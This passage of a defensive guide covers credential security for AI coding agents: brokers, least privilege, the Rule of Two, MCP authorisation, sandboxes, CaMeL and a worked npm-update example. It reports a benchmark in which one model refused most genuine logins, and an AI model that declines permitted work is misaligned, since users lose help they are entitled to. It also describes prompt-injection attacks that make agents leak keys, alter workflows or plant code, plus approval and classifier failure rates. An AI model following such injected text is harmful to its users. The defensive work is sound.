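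This protection covers only GitHub. Anthropic has no dedicated secrets store for these sessions and warns against putting keys in their environment variables, which any command in the session and anyone who uses the environment can read. A team that needs another service's key there has to accept that exposure or do the work elsewhere. The default network setting allows only listed addresses, but the list includes large cloud platforms where anyone can rent storage, so a key could still leak.

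According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud service makes secrets available to the set-up scripts that install a project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the owner turns on internet access. This suits a key that is needed only to download private packages, but not one that the agent needs while testing its changes. A set-up script could also defeat the protection by saving the secret to a file. Owners must store the key as a secret rather than as an ordinary environment variable, which lasts for the whole task according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*.

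OpenAI recommends a credential broker for companies that run agents in their own sandboxes. One key still has to be inside the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it, but it can only be used to connect the environment to OpenAI's service.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, which run agents in CI jobs without giving them any secrets. A proxy holds the model's API key, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent can see most of the machine's files so that compilers and other tools work, but empty folders hide selected locations from it. GitHub accepts that this is a compromise between security and usefulness. Workflows that use Claude or Gemini can authenticate with workload identity instead of a stored API key.

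Copilot's cloud agent, by contrast, can receive secrets in its own environment, where the scripts and tools it runs can use them. In May 2026, GitHub gave these secrets their own category, as *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced. The change makes it easier to give agents weaker keys than release jobs get, but an agent's commands can still read any secrets the owner passes to them. Owners therefore have to check each product, because they can't reliably tell from the vendor's name where the credentials are.

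### When the agent types in the password itself

Some agents have to hold credentials because they sign in to websites for their users. An attacker may then need only a convincing login page to steal them. *CREDLEAKBENCH* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether seven models could tell false login pages from real ones. The services were fictional, the passwords were fake, and the pages ran on the researchers' machines. False pages used tricks such as a misspelled address or a familiar name under an unrelated domain. Each false page had a genuine counterpart, so the researchers could also count how often an agent failed to do legitimate work.

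When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, average leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages cover several kinds of safety instruction. In one of them, the agent received the service's official domain and an instruction to compare the page's domain with it before entering anything:

| Model | Leaks, no guidance | Leaks, with domain check | Genuine logins not attempted, no guidance | Genuine logins not attempted, with domain check |
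|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

The check reduced leaks and increased genuine logins for five of the seven models. A general instruction to act safely had a much smaller effect. Lack of a trustworthy address to compare against seems to have been a bigger problem for the agents than lack of caution.

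Much of the remaining leakage probably comes from the eighth of false cases in which the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so someone on the network could have read the password. Across all the instructions, every model leaked in more than 80% of these cases. The domain check doesn't cover encryption, and a model that leaked in all of these cases and no others would have a leak rate of 12.5%, almost exactly that of the two Claude models. Sending a password unencrypted to the right company is less dangerous than sending it to a thief, so the 12.5% rate may overstate the harm.

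In a second test, the agents sorted an inbox and nobody asked them to sign in anywhere. Leak rates fell for every model, to 1.8% for both Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. A third test put a false link in the inbox alongside a real task and a trustworthy way to reach the service. The best model, GPT-5-mini, ignored the link and signed in at the right address in 27.7% of cases. Where a safe sign-in was possible, Opus 4.8 never leaked credentials, but it never completed the sign-in either.

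The benchmark covers everyday accounts more than programming, and the models it tested are no longer the strongest available. But a coding agent makes the same decision when a project's instructions tell it to sign in to a package registry. A broker can make the comparison in ordinary code, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the page is. The broker should require an exact domain match and an encrypted connection.

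### Moving the booking site off its `.env` file

Suppose the gym's `.env` file contains a GitHub credential, the email service's key, the live payment key and the production database password. The two developers could move in this order:

1. **List the credentials.** For each one, they record who issued it, what uses it, what it permits and how to revoke it. They also check the places that Anthropic lists as common hiding spots, including the files where Git, npm, Docker and cloud tools save logins.
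2. **Remove production credentials from the laptops.** The live site needs the payment key and the database password, but the developers can work with a test payment key and a local database of invented customers.
3. **Start the agent clean.** They remove inherited keys from its environment variables and block its access to credential files in their home folders.
4. **Put one service behind a broker.** GitHub is a sensible first choice because many brokers already support it. A placeholder replaces the credential in the `.env` file.
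5. **Test the broker.** An approved request must work, a request to another address must carry no credential, and a search of the agent's files and variables must find only the placeholder.
6. **Move the other services and replace every old credential.** The developers issue new values directly to the broker or the live server, confirm that everything works, and revoke the old ones.

The last step matters because the old values may already be in Git history, chat transcripts and backups. Moving an old key into a broker would leave those copies working.

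The first three steps might take an afternoon and would remove the most dangerous credentials. The broker needs more upkeep, and the developers may decide it isn't worthwhile for a test key that can't charge a real card. A broker for web requests also won't help with a database that connects in a different way, so the agent should keep using the local copy.

### What to do first after a suspected leak

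If the email service's key appears in a transcript or an unexplained request, the developers should revoke it before investigating. OpenAI also advises revoking a credential as soon as its owners suspect it is compromised. A thief can keep using the key while the developers read logs, and replacing a key needlessly usually does less harm than an hour of misuse. After revoking the key, they should try it again to confirm that the service refuses it. Cline deleted the wrong credential after a warning, and somebody used the one that still worked to publish an unauthorised release.

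Before replacing the old key, the developers should stop the agent session and any job that might have exposed it, or the new key could leak in the same way. They should send the new key straight to the broker or the server that needs it, and give it fewer permissions if possible.

Revoking the live payment key before replacing it would stop the gym from taking payments. If the service allows two active keys, the developers can create a second, switch the site to it and revoke the first within a few minutes. If they can already see someone misusing the old key, they should revoke it immediately and accept the interruption.

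The log review comes last but should start the same day, because some services delete their logs quickly. It should cover the period from the first possible exposure to when the service stopped accepting the old key. The developers look for requests from unfamiliar addresses, unusual downloads, and new accounts or keys that the thief may have created, since revoking the original key does not disable those. They also search for other copies of the key, which may show how it leaked.

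A broker makes this review easier. If every legitimate request goes through the broker, the developers can compare the broker's log with the service's. Any request that appears only in the service's log probably came from someone with a copy of the key.

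## Limiting what the agent's tools and credentials can do

A credential broker stops an injected instruction from stealing the gym's GitHub credential, but the instruction can still make the agent use it. If the broker's rules approve any request to GitHub, a misled agent can delete a branch or read a private repository. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may give its holder access to a system without establishing which actions the holder is authorised to take there.

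Kenney and colleagues scored the risk remaining with their own broker by multiplying likelihood by impact, for a maximum of 25. The broker reduced the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the usual starting point for limiting access. It lists eight principles for designing secure systems, including least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the access that its job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a permission. Complete mediation means that "every access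 to every object must be checked for authority".

Both principles are hard to follow with a coding agent. A developer who asks for a bug fix doesn't yet know which files the fix will touch, so she tends to grant enough access for the worst case. Complete mediation also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The harness can trace a tool call to a session, but can't tell whether the developer's request or a stranger's issue prompted it. Checks therefore have to be based on the action itself. Kenney and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to examine the destination, the type of request, the amount of data and what the user is allowed to do.

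Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, as a harness does when a developer tells it not to ask again. They preferred to deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows something harmful without anyone noticing. They described their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, which is a sensible way to treat them here because few teams could satisfy them all with a general-purpose agent.

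### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Beyond applying least privilege, developers need to know which combinations of access are dangerous. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes one that allows data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to make it fetch private data and send it to them. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He is dismissive of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

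Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes the agent makes as well as messages it sends.

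Many ordinary programming tasks need everything on both lists. Suppose the gym keeps its payment code in a private repository, and a customer reports on the public one that refunds are failing. To fix the bug, the agent has to read the customer's issue, read the private code and push a branch. The developers can remove one of these three abilities, but each choice has a drawback.

The coding agent in Meta's own example works on production systems and gives up untrusted input, receiving only material whose authors the company can trace. The gym could do something similar by restating the bug in a developer's words, but the packages that the code depends on would still come from strangers. Giving up access to the private code would make this repair impossible. The remaining option is to give up the agent's ability to act outside the sandbox, so that the agent prepares the change and a developer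 reviews and pushes it. This is usually the least disruptive choice, and Willison also considers the outbound route the easiest to cut.

Meta allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. For example, the agent could search the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the private code. This prevents a leak, but any injected instruction stays in the context, so the agent could still damage the private files.

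Neither rule covers everything that can go wrong:

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes the agent send out a private key | Covered | Covered |
| A stranger's text makes the agent delete the production database, and no data leaves | Not covered | Covered |
| A stranger's text makes an agent with no private data write a security hole into public code | Not covered | Covered only if the team counts the repository as a sensitive system |
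| A stranger's text makes the agent waste tokens | Not covered | Not covered |
| The agent deletes something by mistake, with no attacker involved | Not covered | Not covered |

Meta says that an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent without sensitive access. That is too optimistic for programming in the case shown in the third row, because the code an agent writes will later run in places the agent itself can't reach. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of injection, and it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

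### Separate identities and narrower credentials

The simplest way to apply these rules is to give the agent one identity for reading and keep another for writing. With a read-only identity, an injected instruction can't make the agent alter the project on GitHub, and GitHub's log shows which identity made each change. The separation fails if one session can use both identities, because text the agent reads with the first can influence what it does with the second. It also doesn't prevent leaks, because read access is enough to steal data. This setup adds a step, since another person or program has to submit the agent's work.

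Credentials can also be limited to particular repositories and actions. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server in which a stranger's issue on a public repository led the agent to private data. The agent could reach that data because its credential gave blanket access to every repository the user had authorised. Willison points out that the server alone supplied all three parts of his trifecta. If the credential had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have used it to reach the private ones.

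Credentials can be restricted only as finely as the service allows. GitHub's permission to write to issues, for example, covers editing other people's text as well as changing labels, as RyotaK noted. Narrow credentials also make it harder to do work that crosses repositories, such as renaming a function that three projects share. Developers who often run into this problem are tempted to issue one broad credential and leave it in place.

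Giving credentials a short lifetime does little to prevent misuse during the session. Adversa's attack on Copilot CLI took 28 seconds, well within the lifetime of a one-hour credential. Expiry also interrupts long tasks unless something renews the credential. Willison advises tying any credentials an agent can see to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

### MCP credentials that work at one server

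When an agent connects to outside tools, more parties handle credentials. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment can span several systems and organisations. MCP's fifth specification took effect on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). It sets rules for handling credentials in these deployments, though the basic rule of one credential per server is older.

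Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the harness to name the MCP server it will use when it requests a credential. The server must then reject any credential meant for a different server. If the server calls another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires it to use a separate credential for that service and forbids it to pass on the one it received. A dishonest tool server therefore can't use the gym's credential at an honest one, provided the honest server checks which server the credential was meant for.

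The specification also lets permissions grow as the agent needs them. A server can specify which permissions an operation requires, and the harness should request only those. If a later operation needs more, the server refuses it and lists the missing permissions, and the harness requests a new credential. But if the server doesn't specify the required permissions at the start, the harness requests every permission the server advertises. Each new request also includes the earlier permissions, so a credential that began narrow can become broad over a long session. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists advertising every possible permission as a common mistake, so an owner should check what a server advertises before connecting to it.

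Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules don't cover servers that run as local programs on the developer's machine, which take credentials from their environment instead. The official guidance is to run such servers in a sandbox with minimal access. Even a credential perfectly bound to one server does not stop a misled agent from sending that server a harmful request. The rules mostly obstruct unattended work, since a job that runs at night may have nobody to approve a new permission.

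### Tool allowlists

An allowlist names the tools and commands that the harness will run. The harness refuses anything else or asks the user first. This works well when the entries are specific. An agent that can run only the project's tests and code formatter can't send an email, even if it reads an injected instruction to send one.

A list of pre-approved commands fails when one entry covers too much. For example, approving a programming language's interpreter approves any program written in that language. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were this broad. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, now ignores rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, but they apply again when the developer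 switches to another mode.

An owner also can't rely on a tool's description. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only, but AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, stresses that these labels are meant to help the harness decide when to ask the user. The server has to enforce the restriction. The project's own files shouldn't be able to loosen the list either. Hightower reports that Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn on auto mode, so a downloaded repository can't enable it.

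Narrow allowlists get in the way of work that nobody foresaw. Debugging often needs an unusual command, and each refusal tempts the developer to approve broader permissions than she needs.

### File sandboxes and outbound network limits

A file sandbox makes the operating system refuse access outside certain folders, so it works even if the model is misled and the developer isn't watching. It stops an agent that follows an injected instruction from reaching saved logins in the home folder or its own settings. It doesn't protect the project files, which the agent needs, or cover tools that run outside the sandbox, as Codex's MCP tools do. It also doesn't protect against code that the agent writes in the sandbox and somebody later runs elsewhere. Builds that use shared caches or files from neighbouring projects will break until someone adds those folders to the allowed list.

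Limits on outbound network requests prevent the agent from sending out what it has read. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, a consumer product built around this idea. Willison welcomed it because fixed rules, rather than another model, restrict the outgoing requests. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, so they can still distort its answers. Its head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone because it removes some features.

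Most teams use a list of approved addresses instead of cutting off the agent's network access, but data can still leave through an approved service where outsiders hold accounts. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed this with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A short list of services that only the team can write to is much safer than a long list of reputable names. With a short list, however, package installations, documentation searches and tests that call outside services stop working until someone approves each address.

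### How often people read what they approve

Human approval is meant to catch what the other controls let through, and Meta's rule relies on it when an agent needs all three properties. The evidence on approval of individual commands is discouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

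In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

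People blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong answer, and Anthropic ran the study to support a change it wanted to make. Real developers with real databases may be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful for permission prompts to be a dependable control.

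Approval works better when people have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that prompts for every command also prevent developers from starting a long task and walking away.

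The classifier has its own gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the same models gave in to only 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160, without these safeguards. The attacks had been tuned against an older model. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a package whose documentation lists fetching a second, malicious package as a routine step before testing.

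Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it changes important production systems. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability calls for protections that people will routinely use correctly. Following this principle, the gym's developers could rely on the sandbox for everyday commands and review only a handful of irreversible steps, such as publishing a release or changing who has access.

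### Planning before reading

All of these controls restrict an agent after untrusted text has reached the model that chooses its actions. Other designs keep the text away from that model. Willison proposed an early version, the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model chooses the actions and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a working system based on this pattern that puts ordinary code between the two models.

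Suppose the gym's manager asks an office agent to summarise the week's feedback from members and email the summary to her colleague Dana. With CaMeL, the work would go like this:

1. The privileged model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools, but none of the feedback. It writes a short program that fetches the feedback, has it summarised, looks up Dana's address and sends the email.
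2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the feedback and returns a summary. The interpreter labels the summary as derived from members' feedback.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The gym's policy might say that members' feedback may go only to staff addresses.

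If one member's feedback contains an instruction to send the membership list to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it. The program has no step that sends the list, and nothing in the feedback can add one. If the hostile text instead corrupts a value that the program uses as an address, the policy check should stop the email. The text can still distort the summary. It can also influence which branch the program takes, if the privileged model wrote a program with branches.

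CaMeL's early results came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading material that contains injections. Maloyan and Namiot cite 77% of tasks completed with provable security. The other 23% were tasks that CaMeL failed to complete, not tasks that an attacker took over. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

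Newer models make the trade-off look different. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. They used CaMeL's separation of plan and data but no policies:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With labels kept between agents |
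|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. The first agent would safely treat a web page's text as data, then copy it into a message to a second agent, which read the message as instructions from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool.

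On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Keeping the labels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had no measured security benefit, because every attack had already failed without it. But CaMeL's fixed plan also holds against attacks that no benchmark includes, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate as general immunity.

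None of these evaluations includes programming, where the approach will probably work less well. A model has to see the error message to decide which file to open next, so it can't plan a whole bug fix in advance. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output so that the planner could write code to handle it, but a test log has no fixed format. Even if the plan were safe, it would produce code written by a model that had read a stranger's text, and that code would execute as soon as the plan reached the step "run the tests".

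Programming teams can still use a coarser version of the idea. Underhill reported that OpenAI did so after Novee's attack on its duplicate-finding workflow, by separating the stages. An agent that reads strangers' text can pass something that ordinary code can check, such as a version number or a choice from a list, to a stage that has permission to act. If it passes a paragraph of advice for another agent to follow, the injected instruction can be passed along with it, as happened between Peters-Gill's agents.

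### A dependency-update agent, before and after

Updating packages suits such a separation because most of the steps are known in advance. The gym's developers run an agent on one laptop to update the booking site's npm packages every Monday. It reads the release notes, changes the version numbers, repairs any code that the new versions break, runs the tests and pushes the result.

Most weeks this doesn't need a model. An ordinary script can raise a version number, install the package and run the tests. The developers therefore decide to call the agent only when the tests fail, which already reduces how often it reads strangers' text. They then change what it may do:

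| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub access | The developer's login, with read and write access to every repository | None. A separate job without a model can open pull requests on this repository, with a credential that expires in an hour |
| Files | Everything the developer can open | A fresh copy of the project on a disposable machine |
| Changes that count | Any file | Package lists and source code. The separate job rejects changes to workflows, rule files and agent settings, and flags changes to tests |
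| Commands | Any shell command | Any shell command, but only on the disposable machine |
| Network | Open | Closed. A script downloads the packages and release notes before the agent starts |
| Other credentials | Whatever is on the laptop | None. The harness calls the model from outside the machine |
| Human approval | A prompt for each new command | One review of the finished pull request, which GitHub requires before a merge |

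The agent keeps its shell because repairing code without one would be slow and the disposable machine holds little that a misused shell could affect. A spending cap applies in both set-ups.

Now suppose that the release notes for one package contain an injected instruction. It tells the agent to collect any credentials it finds, send them to an outside address, alter the workflow that publishes the site, and add a few lines to the booking code. Assume that the model is fooled both times:

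| What the agent tries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collect credentials | It finds the developer's saved logins | It finds none |
| Send them out | They reach the attacker | The machine has no connection, and the failed attempt appears in the log |
| Alter the publishing workflow | It pushes the change under the developer's name | The separate job rejects the change |
| Add lines to the booking code | They go straight into the main branch | They appear in a pull request |

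The last row describes the damage that is still possible. The extra lines may look like a normal adaptation to the new version, and the agent may describe them that way, since the same misled model wrote both the lines and the description. The reviewer should therefore check the lines against the reason for the update, not against the agent's description. If the agent has changed a test, the reviewer needs to know why the old test was wrong. This review is the last control, and merging the pull request after only a glance makes it no more effective than the kind of prompt that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved.

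The pull request can also start a test job before anyone reviews the code. Because the pull request comes from inside the project, that job can use stored secrets. The developers have to run those tests without secrets, or the code the agent wrote could reach credentials the agent never had.

The new version of the package may itself be malicious, even if it contains no instructions for the agent. Its code would do little harm on the disposable machine, but after a merge it would run on the live site, which holds the payment key. Limiting the agent's permissions can't prevent that. The developers could wait a week before accepting releases that don't fix a security problem, to give other users time to notice anything wrong.

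The new arrangement will sometimes fail on legitimate updates. A package might download a file during installation, or a test might need an outside service, and the agent can't finish with the network closed. The developers then do that update by hand. With a few dozen packages, this might happen once or twice a month. If it happened every week, they would probably start making exceptions and opening the network, so it would be better to have the script download the missing file before the agent starts.
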